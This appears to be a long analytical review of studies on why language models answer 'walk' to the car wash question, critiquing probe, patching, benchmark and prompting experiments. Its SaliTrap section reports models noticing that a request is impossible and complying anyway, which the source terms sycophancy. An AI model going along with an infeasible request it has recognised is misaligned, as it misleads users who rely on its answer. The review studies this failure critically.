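HOB doesn't have this fault, because its grader, Qwen3-32B, received a note that the constraint was absent. Human annotators still agreed with that grader least often on the prompts without a constraint. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), a study of models' internal activity by three of the same researchers, also used Qwen3-32B as the only grader. It reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 60% of prompts without the constraint, against 82% in CORE-100. Differences between the scenarios could explain this, but if the grader's instructions described a constraint that was absent, the lower figure would be partly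 due to grading errors.

### Which views the results support

The distance sweep roughly matches what the shortcut view predicts, but the over-applied constraints fit it poorly. A model that only followed cues would do very well on the versions without a constraint, where the tempting answer is right. Models must also have some tendency to reject the tempting answer, perhaps because so many questions of this form in their training text had a catch.

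These results contradict the strong version of the second view, that models have no picture of the situation at all. Changing the errand shifted the scores of all seven models in the distance sweep, and in 88 of 100 scenarios, DeepSeek V4 Pro usually switched its answer correctly. The weak version, that models often fail to work out where things are, fits better because models miss presence constraints most, and those depend on where something is. The shortcut view can also explain this if training text has fewer reminders about a car at a car wash than about a heavy sofa.

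The evidence fits the third view least well. The annotators agreed on what the questions meant, and a mixture of two readings doesn't produce Qwen3-4B's curves. The view could still be right about some models that reason before answering, since the sweep measured only immediate answers and written reasoning can cover what the speaker might have meant.

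## Does the model know the constraint and fail to use it?

The shortcut view and the weak version of the second view both assume that a model knows the car must be at the car wash and answers "walk" anyway. Researchers have tested this kind of claim by looking for the fact in a model's internal activity and by asking the model about it separately from the task.

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (August 2026), Li and colleagues examined the internals of two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, and reached the conclusion stated in the title.

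### Reading a model's activity with a probe

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of a few thousand numbers, called *activations*, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers for a token using the numbers for the tokens before it. The list for the last token can therefore reflect everything the user wrote, and the model computes the first word of its reply from that list.

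A *linear probe* is a simple formula that tries to read one fact from the activations. It multiplies each number *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*.

A positive score means "the constraint applies" and a negative score means "it doesn't". A program chooses the weights using prompts the researchers have already labeled, and the researchers then test the probe on new ones. If it does much better than chance, the activations must differ between the two kinds of prompt.

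Li and colleagues took 100 scenarios, each written with and without the constraint, and recorded the model's activations at the last token. They trained a probe to tell from these activations whether the constraint was present. Both versions of a scenario went into either the training set or the test set, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a scenario from training. At the best layer, it classified 94.5% of the prompts correctly in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B.

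### Four conditions

A probe alone can't show that a model fails to use what it knows, so Li and colleagues set four conditions for concluding this. Two of them involve the *answer gap*, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. For the car wash question, this is the decision score with its sign reversed.

| Condition | What the researchers measured | Required | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
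|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | How often the probe is right about whether the constraint applies | Above 80% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Symmetry | Difference in the probe's accuracy between prompts with and without the constraint | At most 5 points | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Routing | Correlation between the probe's score and the answer gap | Above 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Repair | Change in the answer gap after the researchers insert activations from a prompt that states the constraint | More than 1 with the constraint, at most 1 in either direction without it | +6.38 and −0.84 | −0.07 and +0.03 |

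Both models meet the conditions for knowledge and symmetry but not the one for routing, and only Qwen3-14B meets the condition for repair. Li and colleagues conclude that the models represent the constraint but that this information doesn't reliably reach the answer, which they call a routing failure. Each step of this argument has a weakness.

### What the probes may be reading

The probe may be responding to the wording of the prompts. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well by memorising which words occur, and that researchers introduced control tasks with random labels to detect this.

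The risk is high here because Li and colleagues drew their prompts from the older Heuristic Override Benchmark. They called their set CORE100, but it isn't the human-validated CORE-100 of July 2026. They probably used the older benchmark's rewrites as the versions without the constraint. According to the audit in *The Model Says Walk*, those rewrites differ in length from the originals by 10.2 words on average, compared with 0.25 words in the validated set. In one pair, the speaker needs a car washed before a road trip in one version and wants to buy a friend a gift card in the other. If many of the rewrites are shorter or mention small things that are easy to carry, a probe could tell the versions apart without any information about what has to be where.

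The accuracy at different layers gives a hint:

| Layer | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.5% | 56.0% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| 7 | 83.5% | 88.0% |
| 14 | 87.0% | 87.5% |
| 20 | 93.0% | 88.0% |
| 27 | 94.5% | (has only 25 layers) |

In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe does as well at layer 7 as at any later layer. Early layers mostly process words and their immediate context, so the model probably hasn't worked out by then which errands need the car. Qwen3-14B supports the researchers' claim better, because the probe's accuracy rises another 11 points after layer 7. Some of that rise could come from the model working out what the errand requires.

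*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check for this problem. The researchers trained probes to detect what a request would require of a model, such as looking something up, and trained ordinary text classifiers on the same requests for comparison. They tested both on 220 requests with misleading wording. One request mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests checking a live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. The probes beat the best text classifier by 20 to 24 percentage points, so they were detecting more than the wording. Li and colleagues report no such comparison.

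Choo and colleagues also found that the models did much worse than the probes when asked to classify the requests themselves. This could mean that the models have knowledge they can't express. However, the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while each model saw only four examples, so part of the gap may come from the difficulty of learning the researchers' categories from so few.

### Why the correlation says little

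Li and colleagues treat the weak correlation between the probe's score and the answer gap as a sign that the model isn't using the constraint. But a model that used the constraint perfectly could also produce a weak correlation.

Suppose a model always favours the right answer by 5. The probe's score is high when the constraint applies and low when it doesn't, but the answer gap is 5 in both cases, because the right answer becomes "walk" when the constraint doesn't apply. The probe's score and the answer gap therefore don't correlate. The decision score would be 5 when the constraint applies and −5 when it doesn't, so it would correlate perfectly with the probe's score. Li and colleagues don't say whether they combined the two versions when they calculated the correlation. If they did, the correlation can't show whether the model uses the constraint.

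Using only the prompts with the constraint would avoid this problem, but the probe's score should then be high for all of them. The remaining variation may have little to do with how strongly the constraint bears on the answer.

The 0.30 threshold doesn't separate the models cleanly either. GPT-OSS-20B reaches 0.302 at its best layer for this test, just above the threshold, although the paper describes it as below.

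### Inserting activations from another prompt

*Activation patching* tests whether activations affect the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves some activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites the corresponding activations with the saved ones. If the model now favours "Paris" over "Rome", the saved activations contained something about the landmark that the model uses.

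Li and colleagues saved the activations for the last token of a prompt that stated the constraint, then inserted them into the original prompt at the layer where the probe had done best. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the average answer gap from 1.40 to 7.78, and the odds in favour of the right answer from about 4:1 to about 2,400:1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the gap hardly changed.

The result for Qwen3-14B shows that the inserted activations can change the answer, but it doesn't show what they contain. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, activations at a late layer already reflect everything the model computed in the earlier ones. By layer 27 of 41, a model told that the car must be at the car wash may have computed the answer "drive", and the patch would then insert that answer rather than the constraint. Even if the patch does insert the constraint, that information came from a prompt that stated it,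 so the experiment doesn't show that the same information was present but unused when the model processed the original question.

The small change on prompts without the constraint does not answer this objection, since a patch that carried "drive" and one that carried "the constraint applies" should both make the model recommend driving to the coffee shop. A likelier reason for the small change is that many of the older rewrites offer different options. When a gun safe becomes a desk lamp and the question no longer mentions movers, a patch that favours "hire movers" should have little effect.

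A patch from a different scenario would help distinguish these possibilities. If activations from a question about returning a rental car made the model answer "drive" to the car wash question just as often, the patch would probably be transferring the answer. Li and colleagues mention a control with shuffled donor prompts but don't report its results. They also don't report how many wrong answers the patch corrected, and their average includes scenarios that Qwen3-14B already got right.

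### Why the patch may have failed in GPT-OSS-20B

Li and colleagues call GPT-OSS-20B a textbook routing failure because the probe detects the constraint but the patch has no effect. These results have at least two other explanations.

The answer may depend on information in more than one place. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit that produces the right output only if two components are both correct, so restoring either one alone does nothing, even though the model uses both. Li and colleagues changed one token at one layer, and they acknowledge that a patch across several layers might work. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that other choices of method can also affect the results.

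The other explanation is that GPT-OSS-20B wasn't about to answer when the researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers. They did this immediately after the prompt, but the model normally writes out its reasoning first. Before the patch, the average answer gap was 0.49 with the constraint and 0.05 without it, so the model barely favoured either answer. A patch that late in the network should move the output close to that of the prompt it came from. If stating the constraint doesn't affect the next word, the patch has no effect to transfer. The paper doesn't give the answer gap for the prompt that supplied the activations, which would show whether this happened.

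GPT-OSS-20B uses the constraint in its full replies, though often not enough to answer correctly. It was right 76.5% of the time on the original prompts, 94.1% when the prompt stated the constraint, and 69.4% when it contained an irrelevant sentence instead. Its decision score also changed with the errand in the distance sweep.

### Are there two kinds of failing model?

Li and colleagues also divide 14 models by their most common mistake. Seven mainly over-applied constraints, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B mainly missed them, and five made both mistakes about equally often. They say the patching results show that the two mistakes have different internal causes. But Qwen3-14B is one of the five balanced models, so they didn't patch any model that mainly over-applies constraints. Qwen3.5-27B would have been an obvious choice, since it is one of the seven and they ran it on their own machines.

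The division also depends on which questions are asked. The table shows each model's accuracy when the constraint applies minus its accuracy when it doesn't, in percentage points. Li and colleagues count a difference above 10 as over-applying constraints and a difference below −10 as missing them.

| Model | Older CORE100 | Human-validated CORE-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | +28.7 | +19.8 |
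| Claude Opus 4.6 | +28.2 | +18.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +21.3 | +17.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +21.0 | +16.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12.8 | +16.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +8.6 | +8.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +22.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.5 | +15.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −18.6 | +11.1 |

GPT-OSS-120B changes groups between the two sets, and GPT-5.4 goes from balanced to having the strongest tendency to over-apply constraints. The sets differ in questions, answer format and grading, so we can't say which difference matters most. But the groups aren't stable types of model that would each need a separate internal explanation.

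### Requests that nobody could carry out

Wu and colleagues approached the question through behaviour. Their set of 1,145 impossible requests, called SaliTrap, contains four types:

| Type | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 195 | Carrying 300 kg of sand in an open funnel |
| Wrong environment | 164 | Navigating by compass in a very strong magnetic field |
| Impossible timing or biology | 301 | Studying from the day after tomorrow to raise the mark in an exam already taken |
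| Broken rule | 485 | Paying at a supermarket with amusement park tokens |

The requests average about six numbers each, such as prices and distances, which can lead the model to start calculating. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, rejecting 54.8% of the requests with a sound reason, and MiniMax-M2.7 did worst, at 8.8%.

Models did worse on requests with more numbers, even within each of the four types. Wu and colleagues describe the effect with a formula in which each number multiplies the odds of recognising the problem by e^(−λ). If λ were 0.2 for every number (an invented figure), six numbers would reduce the odds to 30% of their original value. The evidence that numbers do harm is the trend itself, not the formula, which assumes that a number never helps. But the trend compares different requests, which may also differ in length or difficulty. Removing numbers from the same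 request would be a better test.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the set to expose weaknesses, so the scores are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use. They tried draft requests on four strong models, kept the ones that caused failures and rewrote natural-sounding ones that the models handled correctly. All four models are also among the 12 in the final test.

The test also has no matching requests that are possible, such as carrying the sand in a bucket, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Some requests have a sensible reading. The exam request mentions a retake fee, so a helpful reader might assume that the student wants to prepare for the retake.

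### Noticing the problem and complying

The most useful part of SaliTrap for judging whether models know the constraint is a grading model's classification of their replies. Some replies reject the request. Others mention the problem early but give the plan anyway, mention it only after a lot of calculation, or never mention it.

Wu and colleagues define the "hard fail" rate as the share of replies that never question the premise. For GLM-5.1, this rate is 28.6%. Another 27.1% of replies reject the request, and 44.0% notice the problem early but comply. These add up to 99.7%, so almost no replies can have noticed the problem late.

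Yet the paper's "sycophancy index" implies that some replies notice the problem late. The index is the share of replies that notice early but comply, divided by the combined share of those replies and the ones that notice late. GLM-5.1's index is 86.2%, so the two groups make up 44.0 / 0.862 = 51.0% of all replies, and 7.0% notice late. Adding 7.0% to the other three figures would give 106.7%, which is impossible because each reply has only one label. The hard-fail rate must therefore include the replies that notice late, which means only about 21.6% of GLM-5.1's replies never mention the problem.

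The index also exaggerates how often models ignore what they have noticed, because it leaves out the replies that notice the problem and reject the request. With those included, GLM-5.1's share is

44.0 / (44.0 + 7.0 + 27.1) = 56%,

compared with the published 86%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same correction takes the share from 53% to 17%. The table repeats the calculation for all 12 models, in percent:

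| Model | Rejects the request | Notices early, complies | Notices late | Never notices | Complies after noticing early, as a share of all replies that notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55 | 14 | 12 | 19 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 22 | 10 | 22 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41 | 21 | 9 | 28 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 23 | 11 | 38 | 37 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27 | 44 | 7 | 22 | 56 |
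| Kimi K2 | 24 | 42 | 9 | 24 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 16 | 17 | 42 | 28 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 18 | 22 | 12 | 48 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 33 | 9 | 43 | 58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 | 28 | 14 | 46 | 52 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9 | 24 | 12 | 47 | 53 |

GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 reject a similar share of requests. When they fail, GLM-5.1 usually identifies the problem but goes ahead with the request anyway, while DeepSeek-R1 more often doesn't mention the problem at all.

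A model that notices a problem with a request and complies anyway may not have failed to use what it knows. For example, it may warn that a funnel won't hold sand but still provide the budget and schedule the user asked for. That reply is unhelpful, but it could result from a habit of giving users what they ask for. In the car wash question, the model can respect the constraint and still give the user what they asked for, because "drive" is one of the two answers offered. Complying despite a noticed problem is therefore only loosely comparable to answering "walk".

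### Asking again without the task

Wu and colleagues next went back to the cases in which four models had noticed the problem early but complied, and asked the models again in three ways. They added a hint that the task might be impossible, told the model that it was impossible, or dropped the task and asked only about the underlying fact. The table shows how often the grader accepted the new replies.

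| Model | Fact only | Told outright | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 95.5% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.3% | 90.4% | 89.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96.5% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 90.1% | 92.8% | 92.9% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge and that the task suppresses it. But the researchers followed up only on replies that had already pointed out the problem, so it was already clear that the models had the knowledge in those cases. The replies that never mentioned the problem would have been a much better test. The replies they followed up made up only about a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's failures (16.1% of all replies, out of the 76.2% that didn't reject the request) and about 60% of GLM-5.1's.

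The questions were also easy to answer correctly. Telling a model that a task is impossible gives away most of the answer. Asking only about the fact is fairer, but every fact in the set concerned something impossible, so a model that always said "no, that isn't feasible" would have answered every question correctly. Adding facts about things that are possible, such as what a bucket or a working compass can do, would fix this.

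### Three prompts that reduce the failures

Wu and colleagues also tried three instructions on all 1,145 requests with GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The first told the model to check whether the tools and conditions allowed the task before starting, and to stop if they didn't. The second required a one-sentence verdict on feasibility, followed by either an explanation or a response that carried out the task. The third warned that the request might contain a hidden impossibility.

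| Instruction | GLM-5.1: rejects | GLM-5.1: notices late or never | DeepSeek V4 Pro: rejects | DeepSeek V4 Pro: notices late or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 27.1% | 13.4% | 43.0% |
| Check the conditions first | 57.4% | 0.4% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Give a verdict, then act on it | 43.8% | 0.2% | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| Warning | 47.8% | 5.1% | 34.7% | 12.2% |

All three instructions helped, mostly by making the models notice the problem. When required to give a verdict, DeepSeek V4 Pro noticed the problem late or never in only 1.2% of its replies, yet it rejected just 32.1% of the requests. In nearly all of the other two-thirds, it presumably noticed early and complied, since that was true of almost all replies outside these two categories in the main test. Wu and colleagues suggest that a rigid format can produce a routine verdict that doesn't affect the rest of the reply. If so, this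 is the clearest evidence in their study of a model stating the decisive fact and then not acting on it.

We can't tell whether the instructions also made the models reject tasks that would have worked, because there were no feasible requests for comparison. This is a risk, since Li and colleagues found that asking models to list preconditions made them over-apply constraints.

### What this means for the second view

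SaliTrap is strong evidence against the claim that models have no usable picture of a situation. GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem at some stage in about 78% of its replies, without being told that anything was wrong. This evidence applies less directly to the car wash question, because the SaliTrap examples mostly depend on what a tool can do or what a shop accepts rather than on where an object is. The probes add little, since they may have been picking up the wording.

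The weak version fits the results better, because models sometimes fail to notice the problem and sometimes notice it but don't act on it. Kimi K2 noticed the problem early and went ahead anyway in 42% of its replies, and noticed it late or never in 33%. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 16% and 60%. So a single explanation may not fit every model.

The internal evidence doesn't yet distinguish the weak version from the shortcut view. A better experiment would use the human-validated paired prompts, which *The Model Says Walk* suggests for probing and patching. Researchers could also borrow a method from Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who removed the information a probe reads from a model's activations and measured how its behaviour changed. If removing the constraint made "drive" less likely even when the model already said "walk", the constraint must have been influencing its answer, as the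 shortcut view holds. If nothing changed in those cases, the model probably wasn't using the information the probe found.

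## Do reasoning models do better?

If the shortcut view is right, reasoning models should do better, at least when their reasoning mentions the car. The cleanest test is to compare the same model with reasoning on and off, because separate models differ in many other ways.

### The same model with and without reasoning

Wunderlich's test of 53 models includes three pairs that come close to this:

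| Model | "Drive" answers, reasoning version | "Drive" answers, other version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.1 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Perplexity's Sonar Pro | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Only the Grok result is clear. If the two versions were equally good, all eight right answers would come from the same version about once in 1,400 tries. For Kimi K2, both right answers would come from the reasoning version by chance nearly one time in four. Sonar Pro scored higher than its reasoning version, but its four "drive" answers relied on an argument about the emissions from walking, so they aren't evidence that it took the car into account.

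Opper later asked 35 models the question once each in another poll, *I want to wash my car*. Of the 34 answers, 22 were "walk" and 12 were "drive". Grok 4.1 Fast and the newer Grok 4.20 both answered "drive" with reasoning and "walk" without it, and the outputs from both reasoning versions included the explanation that walking would leave the car behind. So reasoning does seem to help Grok.

The format of the February test may exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. Each model had to fill in an answer field and a reasoning field, and some may have filled in the answer first. A reasoning model can think before it fills in either field, but an ordinary model that starts with the answer has written nothing before answering. The Grok comparison may therefore measure the benefit of writing anything before the answer, which an ordinary model can also do if the format allows it.

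Reasoning is also neither necessary nor sufficient. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model with no thinking mode, said "drive" ten times out of ten, while GPT-OSS-120B, which normally reasons before it answers, said it once. (Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite might simply favour driving. Wunderlich asked no paired question about a coffee shop.)

### BrainBench

*BrainBench*, from March 2026, compares two models with and without extended thinking on a much wider range of questions. It has 100 questions, five in each of 20 categories. One category contains errands like the car wash. Another includes the question of whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the troubleshooting steps or phone the provider. The models saw only the question, and a language model graded their replies against a reference answer.

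| Model | Correct in English | Correct in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with thinking | 74.0% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 32.3% |

In English, thinking raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 3.0 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by 3.3. In the Chinese translation of the same questions, it lowered their scores by 3.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. Averaged over the two languages, thinking barely changed Claude's score and slightly lowered GPT-5.4's.

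These differences are small for the amount of data. According to the paper, each model answered every question ten times, which would make 1,000 answers per model. But the published totals are out of 300, so the scores seem to be based on three answers per question. With so few answers, gaps of three or four points would often arise by chance.

The results for single categories are shakier still, because each rests on only 15 answers per model. Converting the published percentages back into answers makes this easier to see:

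| Category | GPT-5.4: change with thinking | Claude Opus 4.6: change with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| What a remark means socially | +4 | +5 |
| Answer stated in the question | +3 | +3 |
| Conditions that spoil a test | +3 | 0 |
| Object must be at the destination | +2 | −1 |
| Key word with a misleading scope | +2 | −3 |
| Stereotyped assumptions | 0 | +3 |
| Relying on a broken device | +1 | +3 |
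| Nested negations | −2 | 0 |
| Everyday physics | −4 | 0 |
| All 20 categories | +10 | +9 |

*BrainBench* attributes the losses to "overthinking", in which a model abandons a good first answer as it keeps reasoning. That may happen, but a single question going from always right to always wrong would also produce a loss of three answers. The gains in the top two rows are more convincing because both models made them. Working out what a remark means socially often requires reconsidering a literal reading, so it makes sense that extra thinking would help there.

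For errands like the car wash, GPT-5.4 gave two more right answers out of 15. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in this category, gave one fewer, going from 11 to 10. Neither change is large enough to support a conclusion.

The paper calls the questions trivially easy for people but reports no human results. That claim needs evidence, because more than a quarter of the people in the Rapidata survey chose to walk to the car wash.

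### Does a larger thinking budget help?

Some developers let users set a *thinking budget*, a cap on how many tokens a model may write in its scratchpad. Li and colleagues varied this cap from 256 to 16,384 tokens for four models, using 100 scenarios with and without a hidden constraint. When the constraint applied, accuracy at the smallest budget stayed within five percentage points of each model's usual score. When it didn't apply, accuracy collapsed:

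| Model | Usual accuracy without the constraint | With a 256-token budget | With a 16,384-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60% | 4% | −2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 22% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 21% | 22% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 76% | 17% | 20% |

Li and colleagues conclude that thinking makes models over-apply constraints and that more of it changes little.

DeepSeek R1's result is a strong reason to doubt this. R1 always writes out its reasoning and has no budget setting, so the researchers recorded the requested budget but couldn't apply it. R1's thinking should not have changed, yet its accuracy without the constraint fell by 59 points, compared with 56 to 58 for the other three models. Whatever lowered R1's score could also explain the entire drop in the other models' scores.

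A grading error is the obvious possible cause, because Li and colleagues don't say what information their grading model was given about the constraint when they had removed it. In the grader audit in *The Model Says Walk*, a grader whose instructions described an absent constraint rejected nearly every correct answer. A similar mistake would sharply lower scores only when the constraint didn't apply, which is the pattern in the sweep. It would also explain why the budget made no difference. The −2% accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests a separate problem, since accuracy can't be below zero.

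Even with perfect grading, the sweep would be a weak test of longer thinking. Anthropic's minimum budget is 1,024 tokens, so Claude's two smallest budgets were in effect the same. GPT-5.4 accepts only low, medium or high effort, so at least two of its four budgets were identical. Only Gemini could receive four different caps, and a cap doesn't force a model to think for longer.

### Reasoning models when a program reads the answer

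The human-validated CORE-100 avoids the grading problem. On it, DeepSeek R1 over-applied constraints in 12% of cases, compared with about 80% in the sweep, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective. The studies used different scenarios and answer formats, but those differences are very unlikely to explain such a large gap. R1's result on CORE-100 shows that a model can reason at length without applying constraints indiscriminately.

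R1 is less impressive on presence constraints. It got 85% of them right in CORE-100, but only 58% on the older Heuristic Override Benchmark, where it answered in its own words. Claude Opus 4.6 got every presence constraint in CORE-100 right, probably without extended thinking, which is off by default in Anthropic's API.

None of this isolates the effect of thinking, because R1 and Claude Opus 4.6 are different models. *The Model Says Walk* didn't vary thinking budgets on its paired prompts. A far better experiment than any of those above would run one model on CORE-100 with thinking on and off, and score the answers with a program.

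### How reasoning can miss the car

A model can reason sensibly and at length without reaching the fact that decides the answer. Suppose a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and the model begins by noting that the walk takes less than a minute. It is now working out the best way to travel 50 metres. It compares walking and driving on time, fuel, parking and exercise, and walking is better on each. The model can make all these comparisons without considering that the car has to be at the car wash.

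A simple calculation shows why more thinking may not fix this. Let *h* be the chance that any given sentence of the reasoning brings up the need for the car. If *h* stays the same, the chance that at least one of *n* sentences does so is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

If each sentence has a chance *h* = 0.2 (an invented figure) of mentioning the car, the chance that at least one does is 67% after five sentences and 99% after 20, so a longer chain of thought would almost always mention it. But each sentence depends on the ones before it. If every sentence about the distance halves the chance that the next one mentions the car, the total is 34% after five sentences and never rises above about 35%. Turning thinking on would then help somewhat, but making it longer would hardly help.

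The explanations in Opper's poll of 35 models illustrate the pattern. They show which considerations accompany each answer, though not the models' hidden reasoning. GPT-5 Mini recommended walking, then listed exceptions where driving would make sense, such as poor mobility, heavy items and an unsafe route. It even included the case where "the car is not drivable". It gave reasons to drive, but only ones that could apply to any short trip.

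Grok 4 mentioned the goal, writing that because the objective was to clean the vehicle, arriving on foot would avoid "adding any dirt from a pointless drive". Claude Opus 4.7 noted that an automatic car wash would require driving the car through it, but still recommended walking. So a model's reasoning has to bring up the need for the car, and the model then has to treat that need as decisive.

All 12 models that answered "drive" gave the right reason. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's unusually clear explanation, an owner who walked would have to walk back for the car and then drive it over anyway. Following the plan to its end gives a reason to reconsider walking, which another comparison of fuel costs can't do.

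In Wu and colleagues' set of impossible requests, DeepSeek-R1 was the model that most often started calculating before it noticed the problem. This is some evidence that a reasoning model can focus too much on the question as first posed, although they didn't compare R1 with a version that doesn't reason.

### How newer models do

Opper's poll of 35 models includes some released well after the February test. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, so the poll must date from then or later. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 answered "drive", while Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 answered "walk". Some of these companies have since released stronger models, so the poll doesn't show how the best current models do.

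One answer per model is also very little evidence. GPT-5.2 answered "walk" in this poll and in all ten of its February runs, but "drive" in a six-model poll that Opper also titled *I want to wash my car*. GPT-5.4 answered "walk" in this poll and "drive" in another six-model poll with the same title. Grok 4 gave ten right answers in February but answered "walk" in this poll. The polls' wording and format may have contributed to these differences, since the two six-model polls gave the models fixed options.

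Unfamiliar questions of the same kind give a better idea of a model's general ability. The table compares each model's accuracy on the 16 presence scenarios in CORE-100, which the researchers ran in July 2026, with its answers to the original question:

| Model | Presence scenarios | Original question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 10 of 10 in February, "drive" in the large poll |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | "drive" in the large poll |
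| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | "walk" in the large poll |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96% | 5 of 10 in February |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 0 of 10 in February, "walk" in the large poll |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 1 of 10 in February |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | "walk" in the large poll, "drive" in a small one |

The best models handle most errands of this kind, but success on the car wash question doesn't reliably predict success on the others. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most selective model in CORE-100 but got the car wash question wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 also got it wrong, yet it rejected more of Wu and colleagues' impossible requests than any other model. It rejected only 30% of those with a missing prerequisite, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. GPT-5.5 rejected the most of these, at 53%.

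### Has the question entered the training data?

A famous question becomes a poor test once its answer appears in models' training data, a problem researchers call *contamination*. A model trained on pages about the car wash question could learn to answer "drive" without getting any better at questions about other errands.

Wunderlich's test largely avoids the problem because it came out on 19 February, four days after Kévin's post, which was too soon for the models to have trained on the discussion. The perfect scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro therefore can't be due to memorising the viral question.

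Later results are less reliable, especially for models that search the web. In February, Perplexity's Sonar Pro gave an argument about calories and emissions. In the poll of 35 models, it explained that the car has to be there, identified the question as the "car wash test" and cited web pages about it. In one of the small polls, it also reported which other models had answered correctly. Sonar Pro had found the answer online, so its success is little evidence of how well it reasons.

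For the other models, the table shows little sign of memorisation. A model that had only learned the famous answer should do better on the original question than on unfamiliar errands, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the unfamiliar errands. The comparison is rough because CORE-100 offers fixed choices and its scenarios may be easier. CORE-100 also excludes the older benchmark's car wash scenario because it failed the human checks even after a rewrite.

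Paired prompts offer some protection too. A model that has memorised "drive" for car washes will probably also recommend driving there to buy a gift card, and lose selectivity. But pairing can't show whether a model that handles both car wash questions would also handle one about a tyre shop. In one CORE-100 scenario, the question is whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. The ten models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average, five months after the car wash question spread.

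## Do prompts that make the model state the goal help?

Reasoning helps with the car wash question only if it includes the need for the car. A prompt can make this more likely by requiring the model to state the goal before it recommends anything. When Jo tested such a prompt in February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5's right answers rose from 0 to 17 out of 20.

### Six prompts for one question

Jo develops InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. Its system prompt includes STAR (situation, task, action, result), a template that job candidates use to structure their answers. InterviewMate had answered "drive" when other chatbots answered "walk", and Jo wanted to know which part of its prompt was responsible.

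The template had the model describe the situation, say what needed to be accomplished, choose an action to accomplish it, and give the result. Jo compared six system prompts, running each 20 times with the car wash 100 metres away. After each wrong answer, the model got a follow-up question: "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?"

| System prompt | "Drive" answers | Corrected after the follow-up question |
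|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Expert role | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 | 14 of 14 |
| Role and template | 17 of 20 | 2 of 3 |
| Role, template and facts | 19 of 20 | 0 of 1 |
| All of these and a note about a recent road trip | 20 of 20 | (no errors) |

The expert role seems to have consisted of two sentences that cast the model as an adviser and told it to think carefully and consider all relevant factors. With the role alone, the model wrote longer replies and its median response time rose from 4.6 to 7.6 seconds, but it still wrongly recommended walking every time. Adding the template raised the median only slightly, to 7.9 seconds, but the model then got 17 answers right. The shortcut view predicts this, since on that view the content of the reasoning matters more than its length.

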